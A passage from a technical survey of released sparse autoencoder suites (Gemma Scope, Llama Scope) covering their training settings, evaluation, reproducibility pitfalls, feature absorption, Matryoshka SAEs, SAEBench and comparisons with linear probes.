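The setting that is hardest to guess is the bandwidth $\varepsilon$, the width of the window around each threshold. Let $\pi_i$ be the value of latent $i$ before JumpReLU acts on it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the average loss changes with the threshold $\theta_i$ at the rate

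$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on tokens where its value was just above the threshold. On each of those tokens, this adds $I_i$ to the reconstruction error and removes a penalty of $\lambda$. The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such tokens are. If the average $I_i$ is larger than $\lambda$, keeping the latent active on those tokens reduces the total loss, so training lowers the threshold.

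Hardly any token in a batch of $N$ has a value exactly at the threshold, so training uses the tokens that come close:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I_i(\mathbf{x}_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(\mathbf{x}_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $K$ is 1 for tokens within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and 0 for all others. To take an invented case, suppose the density near a threshold is 1. A window of 0.001 then catches about four of the 4,096 tokens in a batch. A window of 0.00001 catches one token every 24 batches or so, and that token counts a hundred times as much. A window of 0.1 catches about 400, but most of them are nowhere near the threshold, so they are a poor guide to the effect of moving it slightly.

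According to Lieberum and colleagues, if the window is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. If it is too wide, the SAE is sparse but reconstructs activations less well than it could. They used a value of 0.001 throughout the suite and say in a footnote that it assumes normalised activations. Someone who copied this value but trained on raw activations whose norms were a hundred times as large would in effect be using a window a hundred times too narrow.

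Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who invented the method, made errors in an earlier version of their pseudocode and thank Tom Conerly and Tom McGrath for pointing them out. The published version first sets negative values to zero, a precaution that a reader of the equations could easily miss. Without it, the window would include negative values whenever a threshold fell below half the bandwidth, which would bias the estimate. The precaution has no effect on the SAE's output. The model card now links to a notebook in which Lieberum and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs in two common programming frameworks, so some of this know-how exists as code that people can run.

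### Evidence for the settings

Gemma Scope uses nearly the same settings as the earlier JumpReLU paper, which contains most of the evidence for them. The evidence in the two papers is much stronger for some settings than for others.

| Setting | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth of 0.001 | Sweeps across several layers and sites |
| Rectangular window | Other common shapes gave similar results |
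| Adam without momentum | Lower momentum was slightly better in an early study |
| Subtracting the decoder bias before encoding | Made no difference or helped slightly |
| Unit-norm decoder | Later runs without it reconstructed equally well at the same sparsity; other effects not fully explored |
| Learning rate, batch size, length of warm-ups | The values, without a comparison |
| Shuffling in buckets | A guess that perfect shuffling would help little |

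Lieberum and colleagues say that they did not systematically check the guess about shuffling, and they invite others to do so. The use of JumpReLU has better support. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an earlier design from the same team, at three layers and all three sites of Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as either, and they call it a mild improvement. They also mention very similar preliminary results on Pythia but do not present them.

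Outsiders can rerun the bandwidth sweep on any open model, but they cannot retrain the Gemma Scope SAEs without Google's unpublished training text. They could follow the recipe on public text to test whether it produces good SAEs. If their latents differed from the published ones, they could not tell whether the cause was the text, the seed or a step the paper leaves out.

The choice of training text probably affects how well the SAEs perform. Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on several parts of the Pile and found that they did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The researchers suspect that the training text was mostly English. Someone using the suite to study how Gemma 2 handles Finnish should therefore expect worse reconstructions, and without the training text, nobody outside Google can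 check how much Finnish it contained.

### Evaluation

Lieberum and colleagues measured how much of the model's computation an SAE preserves by replacing the model's activations at one site with the SAE's reconstructions. They recorded the resulting increase in the model's next-token prediction loss, which they call the delta loss. They also measured the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstructions miss. Both measures are averages over 2,048 sequences of ordinary text, excluding special tokens. The L0 in each file's name is also an average over ordinary text.

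The missed variance was roughly the same at all three sites, but the delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Gemma Scope's explanation is that all information from earlier layers reaches later ones through the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention output is only a small part of it. These errors can add up when someone inserts SAEs at many layers at once. Memory is less of a problem, because running the model and SAEs at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision made almost no difference.

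The evidence that people can understand the latents comes from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who tested SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters judged whether each of 405 latents had mostly one meaning, and their ratings were similar for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. In a second test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. It predicted them on the same text it had used to write the explanation, so the test is weak evidence that explanations hold on new text. Explanations of an untrained SAE with random weights also scored above zero, though much lower than those of the trained SAEs.

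At equal sparsity, the transcoders increased the loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP output did, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including a mistake in their own code or in the earlier team's. Publishing the weights with this warning is more useful than withholding them, but a weak result from these transcoders is poor evidence against transcoders in general.

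Lieberum and colleagues also tested the base-model SAEs on the instruction-tuned 9B model. They had the model answer a sample of prompts and measured the delta loss on its answers. The base-model SAEs did almost as well on this measure as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model, but the gap was wider on missed variance. They tentatively suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. The prompts came from the fine-tuning data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a closed Google model, so outsiders would have to use their own.

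### An SAE labelled 68

In a Hugging Face post titled *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi described following a tutorial but using the instruction-tuned 9B model instead of the tutorial's model. The SAE was for layer 20 of the base model, with about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 68 according to its file name. On an 83-token prompt, the first token had 5,245 active latents, nearly a third of the dictionary. The other 82 tokens had between 56 and 155, with an average of 105.

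The code counted only latents with a value above 1, so it could have missed weakly active ones but not inflated the total. ShayanShamsi asked whether the instruction-tuned model was the cause and whether the SAEs worked on such models at all.

A member of the Google team replied that this was expected. Instruction-tuned models generally have larger activations, so more latents fire when a user applies an SAE trained on the base model. This is consistent with JumpReLU's fixed thresholds. If a latent has no bias and is at 90% of its threshold, scaling the activation up by 20% brings it to 108% and switches it on. Lieberum and colleagues had also tried shrinking the instruction-tuned model's activations to the average size of the base model's. The L0 fell, consistent with this explanation, but reconstruction at a given sparsity became very slightly worse, so they saw no benefit.

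Some of the gap between 68 and 105 could still come from the prompt, since an average over thousands of sequences can differ from the value for a single text. Running the same prompt through the base 9B model would settle this, but nobody in the thread did so.

The reply did not address the first token separately, and instruction tuning cannot fully explain its spike in active latents. Wu (2024), in *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, ran the base 2B model with an SAE trained on it and labelled L0 71. On a 14-token prompt, the start token had 7,017 active latents, while the other tokens averaged 72, almost exactly as labelled. Wu's code also lists these counts as the expected output of DeepMind's tutorial, so anyone who ran the tutorial could see the spike.

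A likely explanation for the spike is that Lieberum and colleagues excluded start tokens from training. They state the exclusion in their paper, but its link to the spike is an inference. Without start tokens in training, the SAE was never penalized for having thousands of latents active on them. Start tokens also tend to have unusually large activations, which would push many latents over their thresholds at once.

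### What users still need to know

Anyone who computes L0 on their own prompts should leave out the start token, as Lieberum and colleagues did. In ShayanShamsi's example, including it raises the average L0 from 105 to 167. Including it can also distort a search for latents related to a topic, because a latent that fires strongly on the start token of every prompt will look important for any topic. It is better to ignore the start token's latents than to remove the token from the prompt, because in many models whichever token comes first has the same abnormal activations. The choice is harder with Pythia, whose training data apparently had no start token.

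Users also have to match the SAE to the model. ShayanShamsi was studying layer 20 of the instruction-tuned 9B model. Gemma Scope includes an SAE of the same size for that layer, but the reply did not mention it. At most other layers of that model, users have only the base-model SAEs and should expect the labelled L0 to be too low. Google DeepMind later filled this gap for its newer Gemma 3 models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it promises a version of every base-model SAE finetuned for the instruction-tuned model.

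Each SAE or transcoder needs activations from a specific point in the model. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 20 is the twenty-first layer. The attention SAEs take the combined output of the attention heads before the layer's final linear step, and the MLP SAEs take the output after a normalisation step that many other models do not have. For the transcoders, users must first merge some of the normalisation weights into the MLP's weights, and Lieberum and colleagues supply code for loading the model this way. A vector taken from the wrong side of a normalisation step still has the right number of entries, so the SAE or transcoder will return latents without raising an error.

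## Llama Scope: a university group's sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1

In October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope came out, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai and its partners released Llama Scope, a suite of sparse autoencoders for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the suite with their own open-source library on the SlimPajama text collection, which is public, unlike Gemma Scope's training text.

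The team trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of all 32 layers, along with transcoders for the MLPs. It trained each in two sizes, with 32,768 and 131,072 latents, which are 8 and 32 times the activation's 4,096 dimensions. The total is 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders, though all 256 are called SAEs in the *Llama Scope* model card.

Open training text is still unusual for a suite of sparse autoencoders. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training data for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as proprietary. Its own suite, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, uses the public FineWeb-Edu collection.

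The Fudan team said it wanted to reduce redundant SAE training. Its suite has done so for people whose questions fit it, such as Ferrando and colleagues, who could repeat their entity study on a second model. Another group still trained its own SAE on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, with 262,144 latents, 22 billion tokens and sequences of 4,096 tokens. This was not really duplication, since its dictionary was larger and its sequences were longer than Llama Scope's.

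### How far the SAEs transfer

The team tested its SAEs on sequences longer than those used in training and on the instruction-tuned version of the model, and reported that they generalized to both with little loss. It also compared latents across the two SAE sizes. The larger SAEs split some broad latents into narrower ones, as expected, but also contained features that the smaller SAEs lacked.

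*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and Oliveira, 2026) reports an experiment that applied a base-model Llama Scope SAE to the instruction-tuned model. The researchers added the directions of selected latents to the tuned model's activations and asked five language models to judge which emotion the resulting text conveyed. For 24 of 27 emotions, a single latent was enough to produce the target. This suggests that many directions keep their effect after instruction tuning, but the experiment does not measure how well the SAE reconstructs the tuned model's activations. For Gemma, they used an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model, so some of the differences they found between Llama and Gemma could come from this difference in SAE training.

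### Two recipes

The Fudan team trained with TopK, keeping 50 latents per token, where Gemma Scope used JumpReLU. Most of the other settings differ too.

| Setting | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Evidence for either choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ after warm-up | $8 \times 10^{-4}$, with a decay at the end | Neither team compared the two |
| Adam's $\beta_1$ | 0 | 0.9 | An early JumpReLU study slightly favoured low values |
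| Number format in training | float32 | bfloat16 | Lieberum and colleagues tested bfloat16 only for running finished SAEs |
| Gradient projection | Yes | No | The Fudan team's conjecture that it adds noise |
| Length of decoder directions | Fixed at 1 | Free | Rajamanoharan and colleagues got equally good reconstruction without the constraint |

Adam's $\beta_1$ setting controls momentum. At 0.9, Adam updates the weights using a running average of gradients in which the newest counts for a tenth, and at 0 it uses only the newest gradient.

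Gemma Scope rescales each decoder vector to a fixed length, which undoes any change in length. Lieberum and colleagues therefore removed the part of each gradient that points along the decoder direction, which would only change the length, before Adam used the gradient. The Fudan team suspected that this step, called gradient projection, adds noise and left it out. There is also less reason to use it when lengths are free to vary, because changes in length are kept. The team may be right about the noise, but testing this would require training the same SAE with and without the projection.

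A setting that works in one recipe may fail in the other. For example, simple arithmetic suggests that using Gemma Scope's settings with bfloat16 to save memory could cause two problems, because bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.1, the values it can represent are about 0.0005 apart, so Gemma Scope's window of 0.001 around a threshold there would contain just two or three distinct values. TopK has no such window. The learning rate could also be too small. Adam typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, and if the program stored the weights themselves in bfloat16, a step of 0.00007 from 0.1 would round back to 0.1, though a step of 0.0008 would not. Many programs avoid this rounding problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

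It is hard to say which recipe is better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison slightly favoured JumpReLU, but it used an ordinary TopK SAE rather than the Fudan team's modified version. The Fudan version ranks latents by their value times the length of their decoder direction, since a large value on a very short direction adds little to the reconstruction. The two suites also differ in language model and training text. A fair comparison would train both kinds of SAE on the same activations, to the same L0, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

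### Folding in the normalization

Like Lieberum and colleagues, the Fudan team rescaled activations before training. Suppose it multiplied them by a factor $s$. If $\mathbf{w}$ is one latent's row of the encoder matrix and $b$ is its bias, the latent's value during training was

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (s\,\mathbf{x}) + b = s\left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \frac{b}{s}\right).$$

The expression in brackets uses the raw activation and has the same sign as the training value. Dividing the encoder and decoder biases by $s$, a step called folding, therefore gives an SAE that needs no normalization. Its latent values are smaller by a factor of $s$, which is the right scale for reconstructing raw activations.

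For example, suppose a latent has $s = 4$, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = 0.3$ and an original bias of $-1.6$. In training, its value was $1.2 - 1.6$, which is below zero, so the latent was off. The folded bias is $-1.6 / 4 = -0.4$, so the value on the raw activation is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$ and the latent stays off. A user who doesn't know about the folding and normalizes again gets $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$, which turns the latent on.

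The opposite mistake is to give raw activations to an unfolded SAE. On a token where $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = 0.6$, the latent should fire, since $0.6 - 0.4$ is positive. With the original bias, the value is $0.6 - 1.6 = -1.0$, so the latent does not fire.

Neither mistake raises an error. With TopK, a user could not catch either one by checking L0, because the SAE would normally still return 50 latents, though some would be the wrong ones. L0 becomes a useful check after the next post-processing step, which replaces TopK with a threshold.

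### From TopK to a threshold

The Fudan team's post-processing turns the trained TopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE, so whether a latent fires depends on a fixed threshold instead of on the other latents' activations. A user can then calculate one latent alone, without ranking it against the other 131,071.

The threshold must be in the same units as the latent values. In the example, folding divides every value by 4, so a threshold measured before folding must also be divided by 4. The length of the decoder directions also matters, because Llama Scope did not constrain it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, warn that the raw files are not ready to use until the loading code has folded in the scale and then normalized the decoder directions. They give thresholds of 0.330 and 0.355 for the SAEs they used.

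Suppose a latent has a value of 0.25 and a decoder direction of length 2. Normalizing halves the direction's length and doubles the value, which leaves the latent's contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. The value is now 0.5, above a threshold of 0.330. A user who skips this step compares 0.25 with the threshold and wrongly concludes that the latent is off.

Presa and Oliveira measured 40 directions in one published Llama Scope SAE and found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14, while every Gemma Scope direction they checked had length 1. They call this variation a "silent reproducibility hazard" for steering. If a paper reports adding 10 times a latent's direction, the added vector could be anywhere from 8.7 to 21.4 units long, depending on the latent and on whether the loading code normalized the directions.

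They also needed steering coefficients of 200 to 1,200 for Gemma but only 8 to 14 for Llama, which they attribute mainly to the decoder lengths. This explanation is less convincing, because their own formula divides each direction by its length first, so the coefficient is the length of the added vector in both models. Gemma's activations are probably much larger, so steering them takes a larger added vector.

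Much smaller differences in scale can also change a result. Zhang and colleagues used a group of 12 Llama Scope latents to make the model switch between "is" and "are". The usual latent values produced 175 switches on 304 inputs. They then calculated the values by another method, kept the same decoder directions, and scaled each intervention to the same total length as before. Eleven switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When they instead scaled each intervention to change the model's output distribution by the same amount as before, all 304 outcomes matched the originals.

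### Changes to the files

The weights are in eight repositories, one for each combination of site and size, and a ninth holds only the model card. By June 2026, the *Llama Scope* card had moved from the account fnlp to OpenMOSS-Team and had not been edited for more than a year. The card's revision does not identify the weights, so a citation should give the revision of the repository that holds them.

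The early changes to the weight repositories look like ordinary tidying. Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXTC-8x* repository holds the smaller transcoders. The team renamed its folders around the time of release and added a configuration file in November 2024. A script that used the old folder names would fail with an error, which is inconvenient but much safer than having the weights silently replaced, as happened with Pythia. That November, the *Llama Scope* card still listed support for Neuronpedia and for SAELens, a popular library for loading and training SAEs, as in progress. Both later became available.

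On the current model card, the team advises against using the 32 larger attention SAEs, an eighth of the suite, because many of their latents are inactive. The team had seen the same problem on GPT-2 small, as had Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia. It suggested that attention outputs might contain fewer features, but was not certain of the cause.

In August 2025 the group announced a more specific explanation, that attention outputs lie mostly in a small part of activation space. A latent that starts with a random direction therefore usually points where few activations lie. Its value stays low, it seldom reaches the top 50, and training has little chance to improve it. The group proposed starting the latents inside the part where the activations lie. The card predates this work and still describes the cause as unknown.

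Despite its name, the group's next suite, Llama Scope 2, is for a Qwen model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates it to April 2026. The suite combines transcoders with Lorsa, sparse attention modules that the group had introduced a year earlier. Together they let users trace a computation through both attention and the MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a tool for drawing the resulting graphs. Llama Scope 2 adds to the original suite without correcting it, and someone studying Llama 3.1 still needs the 2024 files.

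### Can anyone retrain one?

No one appears to have published an attempt to retrain a Llama Scope SAE from the open code and data. The materials for doing so are better than those for Gemma Scope. In addition to the paper and the library, the files for the smaller transcoders record the training settings for each layer.

But the library has changed a lot since 2024. Its current documentation, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, has a worked example that trains an SAE on Pythia 160M with float32 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, while Llama Scope used bfloat16 and a rate eight times as high. The accompanying text describes an SAE for block 5, but the code uses block 6. The example also shuffles activations in a buffer of 16,384, while Gemma Scope used about a million. The example may be adequate for a small demonstration, but scaling it up to Llama would not reproduce the original recipe, which requires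 the 2024 version of the code and the saved settings.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2024) credit the project that became SAELens for much of the pipeline's design and some training details in *OpenMoss Language Model Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the library. Someone who retrained from the library would inherit those choices without necessarily learning the reasons for them.

One of the smaller residual-stream SAEs would be the obvious one to retrain first. With a new seed, many latents would probably differ from the published ones, so the first thing to compare is reconstruction error at the same L0. A second run with gradient projection would test the Fudan team's conjecture about noise.

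## What outside researchers found in the released autoencoders

Outside researchers have tested the published SAEs extensively. The defect they have documented best is feature absorption, in which a latent that seems to track a general property fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent represents the property instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) described it less than two months after Gemma Scope came out.

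### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues chose naming the first letter of a word as a task with known answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a new word, and recorded its activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates words starting with that letter from the rest. They then looked for autoencoder latents that separated the words in the same way.

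In one layer 3 SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to fire on words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

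The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues switched off the active latents one at a time and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average of the others. Switching off latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while no other latent reached 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of latent 1085 that points along the probe before switching it off, so the latent for the word "short" itself contained the information that the word starts with S.

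Someone who browsed the top examples for latent 6510 would reasonably conclude that it means "starts with S". A few misses may not matter for getting a rough idea of what a model represents, but they matter much more when using a latent to monitor for bias or deception, especially since it is hard to guess which cases it will miss.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose the direction $(1, 0)$ stands for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ for whatever else is specific to the word "short". Other S words have the activation $(1, 0)$, and "short" has $(1, 1)$. The obvious SAE has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short".

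In an absorbing SAE, the second latent's decoder direction becomes $(1, 1)$ and the first latent's encoder weights become $(1, -1)$. The first latent still has a value of 1 on other S words, but its value on "short" is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the second latent alone reconstructs "short". Both SAEs reconstruct every word exactly, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ the L0 penalty on "short" falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which a general feature was present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time, always together with the general one. The two latents account for an average L0 of $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$ without absorption and 0.25 with it. The SAE they trained with an L1 penalty learned the absorbing solution. When the same features occurred independently, it recovered each correctly.

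They also proved the result for the L1 penalty. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present, $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The expected penalty from the two latents is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, while reconstruction stays perfect. An L0 penalty behaves a little differently, because a weakly active latent costs as much as a strongly active one. In this setting it gives no reward until the general latent switches off completely. TopK SAEs have no penalty at all, but absorption frees one of their $K$ places for another latent, and a variant of TopK also learned to absorb in the artificial data.

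### Measuring it across Gemma Scope

To measure cases like "short", Chanin and colleagues first had to account for feature splitting, which is mostly harmless. In one SAE, for example, one latent fires on lowercase l and another on capital L. The team therefore counted an additional latent as part of a letter's main group if including it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which the whole main group was silent, and estimated the effect of switching off each active latent. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and led the runner-up by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

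$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The team applied this to the 2B model's residual-stream SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, in layers 0 to 17. After layer 17, attention has already copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so switching off a latent at the word itself has little effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. No SAE matched the probe. The best latents in sparse SAEs seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones, while those in SAEs with a high L0 seldom missed the right words but fired on many wrong ones.

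Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at examples, though they argue that a wide range of values would give similar results. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. All the measurements concern spelling. The argument about sparsity applies wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", but the absorption rate for such concepts could be quite different.

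None of the six researchers had helped make Gemma Scope, so this is better evidence than the entity study that people can work from the downloads alone. But the group had experience with SAEs, since Chanin and Joseph Bloom both develop SAELens. They trained a few SAEs themselves, on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and said limited computing resources kept them from training more. The main study used hundreds that Google had already trained.

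### The Matryoshka remedy

Changing the width or sparsity of an SAE did not get rid of absorption, so the remedy had to come from the training objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed training several SAEs inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest uses only the first latents in the dictionary, the next uses those and some more, and the largest uses all of them. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

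$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| \mathbf{x} - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m}\, \mathbf{f}_{1:m}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes, $1{:}m$ means the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term from Gao and colleagues meant to reduce dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

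In the two-number example, suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the first latent fires on "short", the smallest SAE reconstructs $(1, 1)$ as $(1, 0)$, with a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption now adds at least 1 to the loss and removes only 0.1. Two latents in the same group can still absorb one another, because every nested SAE contains either both or neither.

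Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with ones that used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. Both kinds trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

| At an L0 of 40, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
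| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five nested sizes. The loss of two percentage points in reconstruction is hard to avoid, because absorption let the SAE reconstruct more with fewer latents. At higher L0, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from either kind of SAE hurt next-token prediction about equally.

The Gemma Scope SAEs from 2024 still have the defect, since only retraining can remove it. Researchers in the MATS programme later used leftover computing credit to train Matryoshka SAEs for nearly every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and published them through SAELens. Each has 32,768 latents, in nested groups that start at 128. The team trained them on 750 million tokens, less than a fifth of the number used for Gemma Scope's smallest SAEs, and did not tune the settings much. Users who need a broad latent without holes can now use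 these SAEs instead, though they don't match Gemma Scope's in size or amount of training. Google DeepMind also adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2.

### SAEBench

Reconstruction error alone would have ranked the Matryoshka SAEs below the SAEs they improved on. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found the same problem more generally in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, covering seven designs and three widths, with the same data in the same order. They scored these SAEs on eight measures, and also scored SAEs from Gemma Scope with up to a million latents.

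One measure tests whether SAE latents can be used to remove a bias. The evaluators train a classifier on biographies in which profession is correlated with gender, switch off a few latents related to gender, and check whether the classifier then recognises profession better. Another measure, RAVEL, tests whether the latents can be used to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the local language as French.

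Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction at an L0 below 100, but they did best on five of the eight measures in the typical L0 range of 40 to 200. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made latents easier to explain. They also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

The advantage on the bias-removal measure did not appear in Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. The measures that need labelled concepts cover only a small part of any dictionary, and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper, and the two papers use the same evaluation code, so SAEBench does not independently confirm the Matryoshka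 result.

Running all eight measures on an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 110 minutes on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup, so a student can run them. Training 200 SAEs for a fair comparison is a much larger job. Karvonen and colleagues did it once and shared the SAEs.

### Latents against plain probes

Many people hoped that SAE latents would make better classifiers than raw activations, especially with little training data. If an SAE has a latent for "written in French", a classifier that uses it should need only a few examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma Scope for the main experiments and repeated the core ones with Llama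 Scope.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers picked the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with SAE probes among the available methods and one without. Each tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. This avoids unfairly favouring SAEs by trying many and reporting the best test result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner with access to SAE probes chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than the other.

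SAE probes did not help on average with scarce data (down to two examples) or unbalanced classes either. Because wrong labels would make validation data misleading, the team tested that case by comparing one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. The SAE probe often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

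The most favourable result for SAEs came from a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent kept firing on ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression also exposed the labelling problem, but the single latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

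Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Their probes combined information from all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the SAE probes use every token, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a better way of using every token. These percentages rest on few cases, since they correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The paper, however, mentions 60 datasets.

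The comparison shows how easily a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. It does not show that SAEs are useless, since classification is only one use of them, as Kantamneni and colleagues say. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, from the Gemma Scope team, were again co-authors, so this is less of an outside test than Chanin's, but they had little reason to want a negative result.

### What another seed would have found

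All these studies examine particular SAEs, and another training run would have produced different ones. Paulo and Belrose got their figures of 30% and 42% for shared latents by comparing two seeds at a time. They also trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 latents, and found that about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique to one run even with many more seeds.

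The overlap depended on how they trained the SAEs:

| Change | Effect on the share of latents that two seeds have in common |
|---|---|
| More latents in the dictionary | Lower |
| More active latents per token | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| TopK instead of an L1 penalty, on GPT-2 | Lower, even at similar sparsity |

Absorption is probably not the main cause, because it becomes less common as more latents fire per token, but the overlap between seeds fell too. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in every run.

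Latents that appeared under more seeds had better explanations on average, but there were exceptions. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match under the other seed had an alignment of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. Someone who downloaded only the first SAE could not tell from it that this latent was specific to one run.

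### Ten papers on one download

Suppose ten teams each study the same SAE and reach similar conclusions about the model. If the SAE happens to lack a latent or to have absorbed one, all ten inherit the problem. Statisticians describe such cases with an effective sample size. For $n$ equally precise studies whose errors have a correlation of $r$ with one another, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}.$$

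Ten studies with a correlation of 0.5 count as $10 / 5.5$, or about 1.8, independent studies. Adding more studies of the same SAE hardly helps, because the count can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here. If five studies used one SAE and five used another whose errors were unrelated, each group would count as about 1.7 studies, for a total of 3.3.

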